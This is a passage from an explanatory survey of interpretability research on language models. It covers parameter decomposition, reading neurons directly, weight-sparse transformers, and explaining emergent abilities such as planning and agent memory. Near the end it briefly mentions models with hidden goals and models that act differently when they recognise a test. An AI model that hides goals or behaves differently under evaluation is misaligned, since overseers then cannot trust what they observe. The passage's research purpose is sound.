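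They applied the method to CSS, the language for styling web pages, in the four-layer model that Bushnaq and colleagues had decomposed in full. It found 1,638 subcomponents using about 7% of the computation that the full decomposition required. A model made only of these subcomponents stayed fairly close to the original on CSS, with a KL divergence of about 0.6, but its divergence was at least 2 on every other language tested. In English, it tended to repeat "the". Removing subcomponents specific to CSS damaged predictions for CSS but left predictions for other languages largely unchanged.

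Their strictest test used a 12-layer model with 85 million parameters outside its token tables. The model completes "import numpy as" with "np" and "import pandas as" with "pd". The researchers took two pairs of subcomponents, each with one specific to numpy and one to pandas, and swapped the output directions within each pair. The edited model then wrote "import numpy as pd" and "import pandas as np". Its predictions changed little on most other text, including places where "np" or "pd" occurred for unrelated reasons. Training had not optimised for such swaps, so the result is good evidence that these subcomponents store the two associations. But these associations are short memorised phrases, and facts that a model can express in many ways will probably be harder to edit.

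A targeted decomposition is also coarser than a full one. In the four-layer model, it used 77 subcomponents to explain the numpy and pandas prompts, while the full decomposition had 1,708 active on the same prompts. The method can merge two mechanisms that always work together on the chosen inputs.

The decomposition may also miss backup mechanisms. When either of two mechanisms can produce an answer alone, the penalty on importance favours keeping only one. Vigouroux and Sharkey built a toy model that learned the same copying task twice, and the decomposition missed many of the duplicate parts. They found no sign of this for numpy and pandas, but some evidence for CSS. Someone who used such a decomposition to erase dangerous knowledge could remove every part identified and still leave a working copy in the catch-all component.

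## Whether neurons can be read directly

SAEs, transcoders and parameter decomposition all need a lot of extra training, which researchers accept because they believe a model's own neurons are too tangled to study. Ameisen and colleagues called neurons the natural building blocks for circuits but did not use them, because they considered them polysemantic. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* repeated this premise in August 2026. If the premise is wrong, researchers could trace circuits through the original neurons, without error nodes or a substitute network that may not match the original. Several research groups now argue that it is at least partly wrong.

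### A fairer baseline

Ameisen and colleagues compared their CLTs with neurons. They zeroed every neuron whose activation fell below a threshold and counted how often the model's most likely next token stayed the same. Neurons are easier to interpret at higher activations, so the researchers marked the threshold at which neurons were about as interpretable as CLT features. They also wrote that the rest of their method would work with neurons in place of a CLT. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) points out that Ameisen and colleagues did not report attribution graphs built that way.

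Arora and colleagues traced circuits through the neurons of Llama 3.1 8B and compared them with circuits made of SAE features. The task was to choose a verb that agrees with its subject. After "The athlete that the managers like", for example, the model should prefer "does" to "do". They kept the most influential units and set all the others to their average activation. If $m$ is the model's preference for the right verb, a circuit $C$ has

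$$\text{faithfulness}=\frac{m(C)-m(\varnothing)}{m(\text{full model})-m(\varnothing)}$$

where $\varnothing$ is the model with every unit set to its average. A good circuit scores close to 1, and averaging only the circuit's own units should destroy the preference. About 200 neurons came close to passing both tests perfectly, which made neurons about as economical as SAE features.

Earlier comparisons had made neurons look much worse, partly because their baseline was the entries of the MLP layer's output vector, each of which mixes contributions from all the layer's neurons. Using the neurons' own activations made the circuits about 100 times smaller. A better method of estimating influence, which freezes the nonlinearities as an attribution graph does, closed the remaining gap.

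Llama's neurons are gated, so each has two input vectors:

$$a=\text{SiLU}(g)\,u,\qquad g=w_{\text{gate}}\cdot x,\quad u=w_{\text{up}}\cdot x,\qquad \text{SiLU}(g)=\frac{g}{1+e^{-g}}$$

Freezing $1/(1+e^{-g})$ at its current value $s$ leaves the activation as $a=s\,g\,u$. Multiplying each input by its gradient then attributes all of $a$ to $g$ and all of $a$ to $u$, for a total of $2a$. Arora and colleagues halve the gradients so that the contributions add up to $a$. Transcoders still have an advantage, because no single virtual weight connects two gated neurons. An earlier neuron's direct contribution to $g$ is its activation times a fixed number, but its effect on $a$ also depends on $u$.

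The researchers also repeated the Dallas experiment on the chat version of Llama. Their method selected 257 neurons, from which they picked 23 with meaningful descriptions. These fell into six groups that matched the supernodes from Claude 3.5 Haiku, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Changing any group except "state" altered the top answer, and suppressing the Texas neurons made the model answer with the capitals of other states. For most of 50 such questions, changing one "say a capital" neuron made the model answer with the state instead of its capital.

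This is good evidence that individual neurons can carry a step of reasoning, but it doesn't make the whole circuit readable. The researchers chose the 23 neurons by hand, and Arora and colleagues say that a reasonably comprehensive circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily. In the verb task, the circuit needed about 100,000 connections to reach 80% faithfulness.

### Rereading the evidence for superposition

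*Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an October 2026 essay by Cammarata of Goodfire, argues that superposition was the wrong explanation for the tangled neurons of early research. It attributes them mainly to ordinary, fixable problems in the models and the tools. Cammarata calls the essay a "working hypothesis".

Cammarata did some of that early research himself. He and Olah had found a circuit in InceptionV1 in which a car feature seemed to spread into a set of dog neurons. They thought the network was storing the car among unrelated neurons, so that later neurons could recover it from the combination. Cammarata now reports that no later neuron reads that combination. According to a press report on the essay, *推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见* (高, 2026), the supposed dog neurons detect symmetrical objects facing the camera. The neuron for cat faces and car fronts detects V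 shapes, including fox faces and flames, and responds negatively to round shapes.

Researchers had labelled these neurons using images synthesised to activate them as strongly as possible. The training set contained so many cats and dogs that fur and whiskers appeared in the synthesised images. The new labels are more convincing because they also cover images of things other than animals and cars.

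Almost none of the neurons in InceptionV1's last layer were easy to interpret. After Cammarata retrained the model with newer architectural improvements but the same size and data, 99–100% of them were. Neurons stayed readable in versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. Smaller versions had broader neurons, such as one for cars in general instead of several for different kinds of car. In a harsher test that 高 describes, Cammarata cut one layer from 480 neurons to ten and retrained the network. All ten were readable, and one responded to curves that ten separate neurons had previously detected.

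These results seriously weaken InceptionV1 as evidence for superposition, but they are less informative about other models. Superposition suits only sparse concepts, and curves are common in photographs, so rare facts in a language model would be a better test. 高 also reports that SAE features responded several times more broadly than the original neurons, and suggests that the features may be artifacts of the SAEs. A dictionary that was too small could also explain the broad responses.

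*Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* compares neurons in AlexNet, another early image classifier, with principal components, the directions along which activations vary most. The most important components gave more complete explanations than the most important neurons, and people found the components easier to interpret. On Cammarata's account, AlexNet's old architecture would explain this result. Retraining a modernised version could test that explanation.

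### One main job per pole

Cammarata attributes most of the remaining polysemanticity to "recursive generalization", in which a neuron gains new uses that each resemble an earlier one. For example, a neuron that detected "iy" came to detect "diy" and later "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Someone who saw only the first and last uses would think them unrelated.

If this explanation is right, the intermediate use should appear before the distant one during training. Checking this requires a record of training, because it is easy to invent a chain of associations between almost any two concepts. Even if the history makes sense, later layers still have to distinguish between the uses.

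Cammarata counts jobs separately for each pole of a neuron, meaning its positive or its negative activations. If $g=3$ in the formula above, then $\text{SiLU}(g)\approx2.86$, and the activation is about 5.7 when $u=2$ and −5.7 when $u=-2$. If $g=-3$, the gate is nearly closed and the activation is only about 0.28 in size. The two poles add opposite vectors to the stream and can be active in different contexts, so they may do different jobs. Preliminary audits of Alibaba's Qwen3-32B gave these estimates:

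| Neuron poles | Share |
|---|---|
| One main job, often with small related offshoots | about 90% |
| Two related jobs | about 7% |
| Not yet understood | about 2–4% |

In 2023, an OpenAI project that Cammarata had started found that only about 1.7% of neurons were interpretable, even by its most generous measure. In the one-layer model that Bricken and colleagues studied that year, the median neuron scored 0 out of 14 for interpretability. The models, tools and standard for success have all changed since then, so the difference can't be attributed to the models alone.

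Cammarata acknowledges that the 90% figure depends on what counts as one job and on how weak an activation has to be before the audit ignores it. For example, a neuron for the Titanic responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. It also seemed to activate in unrelated contexts until the researchers noticed that many of these activations came just before the word "boat". The audit tool had missed this because it looked only at earlier text. That correction is reasonable, but if researchers can keep looking until an odd activation makes sense, the estimate will tend to rise. A stronger test would fix the rules for "one job" in advance and have outsiders apply them.

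### Predicting when a neuron is active

The companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), relies less on such judgements. It studies Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a model whose MLP layers are split into experts. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues first zeroed the weakest 92.2% of expert neuron activations on each forward pass. This raised the prediction loss by 2.9%, which suggests that the strong activations account for most of the experts' effect on the model's predictions.

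To find each neuron's roles in the circuits around it, they then traced which earlier neurons drove it and which later ones used its output, and clustered the results into "modes". Most neurons had a single mode or one that mattered far more than the rest. One neuron for Colorado, for instance, had a rare second mode for tornadoes. The researchers accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

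AI agents experimented on the neurons and wrote descriptions of them, which other tests then used to predict the neurons' behaviour:

| Test | Task | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Decide from the description whether a passage activates the neuron | 95% accuracy against random text |
| Simulation | Predict strong activations token by token and use them in place of the real ones | 73% of the restorable damage from ablating the neuron recovered |
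| Input synthesis | Write text that activates the neuron | Stronger activations than any in 10 billion tokens of text |

Detection is fairly easy when the comparison passages are random text. For a neuron that responds to Colorado, the description "US states" is too broad, but it would still separate passages about Colorado from most random ones. Simulation is more demanding because the predicted values have to work inside the model. If ablating a neuron did 10 units of damage and at most 8 could be restored, a score of 73% would mean restoring 5.84 units. Input synthesis shows that a description captures what activates the neuron most strongly, but not what its weaker activations do.

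Tigges and colleagues also used random directions as a baseline. A flexible method might find a few tidy modes in any direction, so high scores favour neurons as the unit of analysis only if random directions score clearly lower. An earlier result from Korznikov and colleagues counts against reading neurons directly. In the much smaller ordinary model they tested, descriptions of neurons predicted the neurons' activity not much better than guessing. Weaker descriptions or a less readable model could explain the difference between the two results.

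### How many neurons a prediction needs

A 2.9% rise in the loss can represent a lot of learning. In the four-layer model that Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed, a rise of about 5% was equivalent to losing nearly three quarters of the training compute. The 92.2% figure also excludes the shared expert, a part of the layer that processes every token, which Tigges and colleagues left untouched. When the shared expert is included, Tigges and colleagues' rule keeps about 18% of the active neurons, according to *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026). Ranking all the neurons together reduces this to 12% for the same loss.

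inneratom-ai applied the same 2.9% limit to 23 open models. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%. But the total number of neurons grew 36-fold, so the number needed for each token still rose steeply. The same happened in every family of dense models, which run all their neurons on every token:

| Family | Model sizes | Neurons needed per token |
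|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 |

These numbers are consistent with the 200-neuron circuits of Arora and colleagues, which explain only the choice between two forms of a verb, with everything else held at its average. Preserving all of a model's predictions is a much larger task. Together, the results suggest that a small set of neurons can explain a chosen behaviour, but that a full account of even one token in a large model would still be far too long to read.

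Neurons in mixture-of-experts models may also look easier to interpret than they are. A router sends each token to a few experts, so an expert's neurons process only some of the text. In two such models, inneratom-ai sorted the same tokens with a standard clustering method instead, and the neurons looked almost as selective. The router's sorting could therefore account for much of the apparent selectivity in those models. It may matter less in the model Tigges and colleagues studied, where the choice of expert depends less on the token itself.

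Another objection concerns the text used to test neuron descriptions. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) argues that interpretability is most useful when a model behaves unexpectedly, so researchers should test descriptions on unusual inputs, such as gibberish, jailbreaks and patterns that the model has to learn from the prompt. A description that works on ordinary text could fail on all of these.

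### Readable neurons can coexist with superposition

Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, define a neuron's meaning by its output instead of by what activates it. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B promotes the token "John" both for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. The neuron looks polysemantic when judged by its inputs, but its output has one clear function, promoting "John", which an automatic description of its inputs failed to mention.

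In the sampled cases, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once at most about 1% of the time. Neurons' outputs kept roughly the same meaning across most of the model when moved to other layers. Facts were more spread out, and making the model get one wrong usually required changing many neurons, though most of these represented related concepts. A readable neuron may therefore be only a small part of what a researcher wants to explain, and the researcher still has to work out how the parts combine.

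Superposition could also exist elsewhere in the model. The forum post *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* distinguishes superposition from neuron polysemanticity. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects overlapping directions in the residual stream but not among the neurons, because the stream needs compression much more and superposition everywhere would create too much interference. Linsefors also points out that VPD found fewer live MLP subcomponents than there are neurons. However, VPD's decomposition was incomplete, and superposition might occur in the part it missed.

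If Linsefors is right, researchers could read neurons directly instead of using a transcoder's features, but interference weights would still be a problem because neurons are connected through the same crowded residual stream.

### Training models with mostly zero weights

Another way to avoid a substitute network is to train a model whose original parts are easier to read. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI did this by forcing most of the weights to be zero. After each training step, they kept only the largest entries of every weight matrix, and they gradually lowered the number kept. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. The sparse MLP layers of Korznikov and colleagues limit how many neurons are active, whereas this method limits each neuron to reading from and writing to a few entries of the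 residual stream. This makes the model less likely to spread a concept over many entries.

They trained the models on Python code and tested them on 20 simple tasks, such as choosing whether to close a string with a single or double quotation mark. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that still performed well with all other parts held at their average activations. The sparse model's circuits were about 16 times smaller than those of an ordinary model with the same prediction loss. Removing only the circuit severely damaged performance, so the circuit was necessary as well as sufficient.

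The circuit for quotation marks has 12 nodes and nine edges, each a single nonzero weight, and it can be described without a reconstruction or an error node. One neuron in the first MLP layer detects either kind of opening mark, and another has a positive value for double marks and a negative value for single marks. A later attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's value to the end of the string, where it determines the closing mark.

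A second circuit determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. An attention head averages an "open bracket" signal over all the tokens so far, and a later head checks whether the average is high enough to indicate a nested list. If the cut-off were 0.15, the model would answer correctly after ten tokens, because two open brackets would give an average of 0.2 and one would give 0.1. After 40 tokens, two open brackets would give an average of only 0.05, so the model should output one closing bracket instead of two.

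Gao and colleagues found that the full model did fail on long lists in this way. They could also fool it with an unmatched bracket in an earlier comment. Ordinary models of similar ability failed on long lists too. These results are unusually strong evidence for a circuit, because the circuit predicted mistakes on inputs the researchers had not used to find it.

The researchers chose the three circuits they studied closely for their apparent simplicity, and each took about a day's work. Even the bracket circuit is more complex than its short description suggests. Its six main channels have 283 connections to the rest of the network, and parts left out of the description add another 1,217. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) offers some evidence of interpretability beyond chosen tasks, reporting that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights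 are interpretable one at a time, far more than in ordinary models.

The main drawback of sparse models is that they need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power to train and run as ordinary models of similar ability. Making a model wider while keeping the number of nonzero weights fixed improved both its predictions and its circuits. However, Gao and colleagues could not scale beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights without losing interpretability, and they don't expect such models ever to match the most capable ones.

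They therefore tried to connect a sparse model to an existing dense one. They trained the sparse model together with "bridges", which translate activations between the two models before every attention and MLP layer. During training, they also ran hybrids that switched from one model to the other partway through, and penalised differences between the hybrids' predictions and the dense model's. To test the link, the researchers changed a node in the sparse model and carried the change across a bridge. Changing the node for the type of quotation mark made a four-layer dense model much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quotation mark. A similar change made it more likely to end a line with a colon, but the effect was weaker.

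The researchers picked both nodes by hand, and the dense model was small. A bridged sparse model is also a substitute network, so the same doubts about its faithfulness apply. Gao and colleagues suggest saving computing power by bridging only a narrow set of important tasks. This would make larger dense models more practical to study but leave the rest of their behaviour unexplained.

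## Can decomposition explain emergent capabilities?

Most studies so far explain what a single trained model does. It is harder to explain why a larger or longer-trained model can do things that a smaller or less-trained one could not. Researchers call such abilities emergent, but they use the word in several ways.

### What "emergent" means

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) defined an emergent ability as one that smaller models lack and larger models have, so nobody could predict it by extrapolating from the smaller ones. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, 2025) gives the example of three-digit addition. A model with 6 billion parameters got 1% of the answers right, one with 13 billion got 8%, and one with 175 billion got 80%.

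An ability can also appear abruptly while a single model is training. On some benchmarks, models did no better than guessing until their prediction loss fell below a certain value, and then improved quickly.

Other writers call an ability emergent if training did not aim at it, whether or not it appeared suddenly. One such ability is in-context learning, in which a language model trained to predict the next token picks up a new task from a few examples in the prompt.

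These meanings call for different evidence. Researchers need to compare separate networks to explain a jump between model sizes, and checkpoints (saved copies) of the same network to explain a jump during training. To explain an ability that training did not aim at, they need to show why it helps the model predict text.

### Whether the jump is real

In 2023, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that many of the jumps came from the way researchers scored the answers. Suppose a model gets each token of an answer right with probability $p$, and its errors are independent. It then gets all $L$ tokens right with probability $p^L$. The table applies this to five invented models, in order of size, and answers of ten tokens:

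| Model | Accuracy per token | Wrong tokens per answer | Fully correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 59% | 4.1 | 0.5% |
| B | 69% | 3.1 | 2.4% |
| C | 79% | 2.1 | 9.5% |
| D | 89% | 1.1 | 31% |
| E | 99% | 0.1 | 90% |

Each model's per-token accuracy is ten points higher than the previous model's, but the share of fully correct answers rises by 59 points in the last step alone. A small test can make the jump look even sharper. On 100 questions, model A has about a 60% chance of getting none right, which would make it seem to lack the ability altogether.

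Schaeffer and colleagues found this pattern in the GPT-3 family's arithmetic. The jumps disappeared when they counted the number of wrong tokens in each answer. With more test questions, even the smallest models scored above chance. On BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, over 92% of the abilities that earlier researchers had labelled emergent appeared under two metrics, neither of which gives partial credit.

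Berti and colleagues reply that counting wrong tokens is a poor way to measure arithmetic ability, since an answer of 2724 instead of 9724 has one wrong token but is off by 7,000. They also list tasks, such as French-to-English translation, on which performance jumped even with partial credit.

*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (Zhao, Qin et al., 2025) attributes some jumps in capability to chance. The researchers trained hundreds of small transformers to add long numbers, varying model size and random seed. At many sizes, the models split into two clusters, those that could add numbers longer than any they had trained on and those that mostly failed. The share of successful models rose gradually with size, but someone who trained only one model per size could see a sudden jump. The clusters remained when the researchers replaced exact-match accuracy with a continuous measure based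 on prediction loss.

They found a similar split in a language model, Qwen2.5-0.5B. They reset its last attention layer and output matrix to random values, then trained 80 copies on a mixture of news text and multiple-choice questions. When questions made up 10% of the data, one group of copies scored near zero and another scored 25% (the level expected from guessing) or higher. The low-scoring copies had not learned to answer in the multiple-choice format, so part of the measured ability was knowing how to format an answer.

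Chance also makes it harder to explain an ability by comparing a small model with a large one. A mechanism found only in the large model could be due to its size or its random seed. The objection that a sudden jump in ability may only reflect the choice of metric is less of an obstacle, because a smooth improvement also has a cause inside the model.

### What an explanation would need

To explain why one model can do something that another can't, researchers would need:

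1. a mechanism in the able model that produces the behaviour;
2. evidence that the less able model lacks this mechanism or has a weaker form of it;
3. a way to tell which parts of the two models correspond;
4. an experiment on the original models, such as removing the mechanism from one or strengthening it in the other.

Berti and colleagues propose a similar standard and add that the mechanism should explain the behaviour without referring to individual weights. They write that most of the 137 emergent abilities catalogued in 2022 have not been tested against this standard.

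None of the methods in the earlier sections meets every requirement by itself:

| Method | Mechanism | Matching parts | Experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcoders with attribution graphs | Traced for one prompt, with attention frozen | By comparing labels | Change features in the original model |
| Crosscoders | Shared features, but not the computation between them | Built in | Change features in each model or checkpoint |
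| Parameter decomposition | Traced, in small models so far | By comparing labels or directions | Remove or edit parts of the weights |
| Original neurons | Traced, often through hundreds of neurons | Exact between checkpoints, by labels between sizes | Change the neurons |

A neuron keeps its place in the network throughout training, although its function may change. Neurons in models of different sizes cannot be matched by position in this way.

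It is difficult to show with any of these methods that something is absent from a model. If a transcoder for a small model has no feature for some concept, the model may lack the concept, or the transcoder may have failed to capture it.

### Planning in models of different sizes

*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* comes close to meeting the listed criteria for a simple ability. Hanna and Ameisen built attribution graphs for five Qwen-3 models, with 0.6, 1.7, 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters, using a separate transcoder for each layer.

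They say that a model plans only if its internal representation of a later word causes it both to write that word (forward planning) and to choose earlier words that fit it (backward planning). Finding a future word in the activations is therefore not enough to show planning. In "The capital of Texas is Austin", a model may already represent Austin when it reads "Texas", but this doesn't meet the definition because the model would write "is" whatever the capital was.

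In the main task, the models had to continue sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is". A model that is going to write "accountant" should write "an" first. The 14-billion-parameter model wrote "an" in over 80% of the cases that called for it. The two smallest models always wrote "a", and the other two fell in between. In another task, the models had to choose "is" or "are" before a number they had calculated. The smaller models wrote phrases such as "there are 1 dog" even though they could do the arithmetic.

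In a typical graph from the largest model, planning features for "accountant" promoted features for saying "an", which promoted the word itself. To test this, Hanna and Ameisen zeroed the planning features in sentences that a model had completed correctly, and "an" became less likely. In sentences that a model had got wrong, multiplying the planning features by five made "an" more likely, while multiplying random features did not. Boosting the planning features had much less effect when all other features were held fixed. The planning features therefore act largely through later ones, as in the graph.

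The boost also worked in the 4- and 8-billion-parameter models, which suggests that they have the same mechanism but don't use it reliably. When these models failed to write "an", they had far fewer active planning features than when they succeeded. The largest model had many active whether it succeeded or failed. Strengthening the suspected mechanism improved the weaker models, which is unusually good evidence for a difference between models.

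The weakest part of the study is how it matches features across models. Each model has its own transcoders, so Hanna and Ameisen used a rule to find planning features. A feature qualified if it was active on the last word of the prompt and either promoted the planned word or had that word in five of its ten most activating passages. The rule finds features with similar meanings but can't show that they have the same function in each model. The ability also improved gradually between 4 and 14 billion parameters, so the study explains a difference between model sizes, not a sudden jump.

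Performance depended on training and task as well as size. Among models with at least 1.7 billion parameters, the base versions were better than the instruction-tuned versions at choosing "an" but worse at choosing "is". On a Spanish task that required "el" or "la" before a noun, no model produced "la" in more than 60% of the cases that needed it. The graphs for that task contained few planning features, and changing those features had little effect.

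The models mostly failed to plan over longer distances. The researchers asked them to complete 985 rhyming couplets, and the largest model rhymed about 60% of the time. The researchers then suppressed the rhyme features at the end of the first line and added those for a different rhyme. The two largest models switched to the new rhyme in about 40% of cases. This is forward planning, but the models did not choose the earlier words in the line to lead up to the new rhyme. When the researchers removed the last word and kept steering, the models produced the new rhyme as often after the original line as after the rewritten one. The researchers found no strong backward planning of the kind seen in Claude 3.5 Haiku's couplets.

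Some graphs contained features for a word shortly before the model produced it, such as "night" before "in the night". Hanna and Ameisen used such features to steer the models towards chosen words in simple stories. Even in the largest model, only about 10% of the outputs contained the chosen word, made sense and adapted the preceding words to fit it.

### Memory in AI agents

In *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (May 2026), Mao, Zhao and colleagues looked for the mechanisms that let agents remember information from earlier conversations. They studied Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, using mem0, an open-source memory system that calls a language model separately for three jobs: extracting facts from a conversation (Write), deciding whether to add, update, delete or leave stored facts (Manage), and answering questions from retrieved facts (Read). In one example, the smallest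 model overwrote a fact about the user's car with an unrelated preference for hiking, while the 8-billion-parameter model kept the fact about the car.

For each job, the researchers drew 200 graphs and picked the ten features that recurred most often. They zeroed these features on new examples and measured how much the probability of the model's original answer changed. The table shows how much larger this change was than when they zeroed random features from the same layers:

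| Model | Write | Manage | Read |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3 0.6B | 0.004 | 0.259 | 0.012 |
| Qwen-3 4B | 0.697 | 0.417 | 0.374 |
| Qwen-3 8B | 0.224 | 0.172 | 0.142 |
| Qwen-3 14B | 0.351 | 0.048 | 0.146 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 0.06 | 0.27 | 0.05 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.29 | 0.41 | 0.33 |

In both families, the smallest model has a clear effect only for Manage, and effects for Write and Read appear at 4 billion parameters. Mao and colleagues conclude that models can choose what to do with a memory at a smaller size than they need to reliably extract or use its content.

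These numbers are a poor guide to ability, though. Zeroing the Write and Read features of the smallest Qwen model had almost no effect, yet the model recalled 54% of the facts and answered 34% of the questions. Between 4 and 14 billion parameters, recall rose from 84% to 92% while the effect for Write halved. Larger models seem to spread the computation over more features. At 8 billion parameters, zeroing 100 features instead of ten raised the effect for Write from 0.224 to 0.358. A small model could also spread the computation over many features, so a weak effect there doesn't show that the mechanism is missing.

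The order also depends on the memory system. With A-MEM, which has the model write keywords and tags instead of sentences, the effect for Write was sizeable even at 0.6 billion parameters.

Strengthening the Write and Read features was less successful than strengthening the planning features. It consistently improved recall only in the 8-billion-parameter model, by two or three points. In the 4-billion-parameter model, multiplying the features by five cut recall from 84% to 22%. In the largest model, removing them raised recall from 92% to 97%, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that the model needs them to remember facts.

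In models with at least 4 billion parameters, Write and Read shared a group of features in the last layers. Mao and colleagues also presented the same facts to the 8-billion-parameter model in ordinary text, without calling them memories, and the features responded similarly but not identically. They infer that the memory system reuses a mechanism the model already had for answering from supplied text. An agent can therefore gain a new ability without a new mechanism in the model.

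### Following features through training

A crosscoder avoids the matching problem by learning one set of features for several networks. *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training* (Ge, Shu et al., 2025) trained crosscoders on 32 checkpoints of Pythia-160M and of Pythia-6.9B, from the random initial weights to the end of training at step 143,000. The design is the same as for a crosscoder over several layers, except that each feature $i$ has a separate decoder vector $d_i^{\theta}$ for each checkpoint $\theta$ instead of each layer. The sparsity penalty discourages a feature from contributing where it doesn't help, so the length of $d_i^{\theta}$ shows how strongly the feature is present at that checkpoint. If the lengths at three successive checkpoints were 0.02, 0.1 and 1, the feature would have formed mostly between the last two.

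The encoder reads all the checkpoints at once, so a feature can be active on a token because of a pattern that exists only in later checkpoints. To check the decoder-length measure, Ge and colleagues trained simple classifiers to predict each feature's activity from the activations of one checkpoint. The classifiers made larger errors where the decoder vectors were shorter, with an average correlation of −0.87, so the lengths do reflect what each checkpoint contains.

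Some features were already present in the randomly initialized network and later faded. Most of the others began to form around step 1,000, after the loss had already dropped sharply. During that drop, the model learned how common each token is and which tokens tend to follow each other.

Features that depend on the previous token appeared mostly between training steps 1,000 and 5,000. Induction features, which help a model continue a sequence it has seen earlier in the text, appeared mostly between steps 10,000 and 100,000. This order makes sense because the attention heads responsible for induction rely on heads in earlier layers that attend to the previous token. Across 100 features, those a language model rated as more complex tended to peak later, but the correlation was only 0.31.

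Ge and colleagues also linked features to a specific ability, choosing the right verb form in sentences such as "The teachers near the desk are". Features for plural nouns formed first, then features that mark phrases such as "near the desk" and where they end. At checkpoints throughout training, removing a few tens of features from one layer disrupted the model's choice of verb form, and keeping only a few tens largely preserved it.

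This study handles matching and experiments well, but it shows only which features exist in the middle layer, not how the model computes them. It also can't show how suddenly features form. Some seemed to appear abruptly and others gradually, but the last eight checkpoints are about 14,000 steps apart, so a feature that appears between two of them might have taken 100 steps to form or 10,000.

*Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) compares two or three checkpoints at a time and measures how much each feature affects the model's output at each checkpoint. In a Pythia model, a feature for the word ending "-ans" had 53% of its total effect at the checkpoint after one billion training tokens and 15% at the one after 286 billion. Crosscoders worked less well when the checkpoints were far apart in training, and more of their features were never active.

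The same design could in principle connect models of different sizes, because each network has its own encoder and decoder matrices.

### When dictionaries disagree

Comparing separately trained dictionaries can suggest changes that never happened. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs with about 131,000 features on one MLP layer of Llama 3 8B, changing only the random seed. The SAEs shared only 30% of their features. If one SAE had been trained on an old model and another on a new one, a researcher could have mistaken the other 70% for new concepts.

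Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, found that the features that reappeared from one SAE to the next carried most of the information needed for reconstruction and prediction. The others had little effect individually and mostly responded to rare details of wording. As a group, they often covered the same few dimensions in every SAE, but each SAE divided those dimensions differently. Researchers may therefore do better to compare groups of features than single ones. They could also train two dictionaries on each model to learn how much disagreement to expect when the model hasn't changed.

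Per-layer transcoders were fairly consistent in the four-layer model used to test parameter decomposition, so the problem may be smaller for them. This would still need to be checked in larger models.

### Long tasks and missing attention

A graph for a single token works for studying a choice between "a" and "an", but a reasoning model may write thousands of tokens before it answers. Explaining a 5,000-token solution this way would take 5,000 graphs, each with its own features to label and group. Even all of these graphs together would not automatically show which early step made a later one possible.

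Mao and colleagues reduced the problem by tracing each of the three memory jobs at the token where the model starts its answer. A hidden goal, however, might not produce any single token that reveals it. Hanna and Ameisen suggest starting a graph from a broader event, such as the decision to refuse a request, by finding a direction in the activations that represents that event. They note that few researchers have tried this.

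Both studies also froze attention, where a new ability may originate. Berti and colleagues describe research on abstract pattern tasks, such as recognising that two sequences both have the form ABA. The researchers found three groups of attention heads. The first turns tokens into variables, the second continues the pattern and the third turns the result back into a token. This mechanism appeared in models from three families with 2 to 72 billion parameters. Four GPT-2 models with up to 1.5 billion parameters lacked robust versions of the first group and did poorly on the task. A graph with frozen attention would not show how these heads recognised the pattern.

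### Why training produces a mechanism

A circuit shows how a model does something but doesn't explain why training led it to do so. Hanna and Ameisen suggest that models learn to plan late because planning is hard to implement and simpler methods reduce the loss first. They also cite the possibility that ordinary training reduces the need to plan, since the model always sees the correct earlier words, even where it would have chosen wrongly. Both ideas are plausible, but the study doesn't test them. Testing them would require training models under different conditions, as Harrasse and colleagues did when they varied the share of English in the training data.

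A circuit for one ability also does not predict which ability will emerge next. Berti and colleagues review a forecasting method that does not use circuits. It fine-tunes small models on a task and extrapolates from the results to predict when larger models will acquire the ability, but only up to about four times the scale of the models tested. Another study measured how consistently a mixture-of-experts model routed related texts through the same experts. This measure correlated above 0.97 with the model's test accuracy during training. It can show that an ability is improving, but not what the model has learned.

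The most complete explanation in their survey comes from a two-layer transformer in which in-context learning appeared during training and later gave way to another strategy. Singh and colleagues found that both strategies used the same heads in the second layer. The switch happened when heads in the first layer stopped attending to the previous token and began attending to their own position. Based on a simple mathematical model of the two strategies, the researchers then changed the training data so that examples in the prompt exactly matched the question. This made in-context learning last, both in the small network and in 12-layer transformers. The small network had no MLP layers for a transcoder to replace.

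## What these methods have been worth in safety work

Safety teams need to detect harmful requests, find out why a model misbehaved and check whether it acts differently when it recognises a test. Decomposing a model's computations is worth the effort for these tasks only if it does better than a simpler method, or works where no simpler method exists.

The simpler methods are very cheap. A linear probe is a classifier that computes

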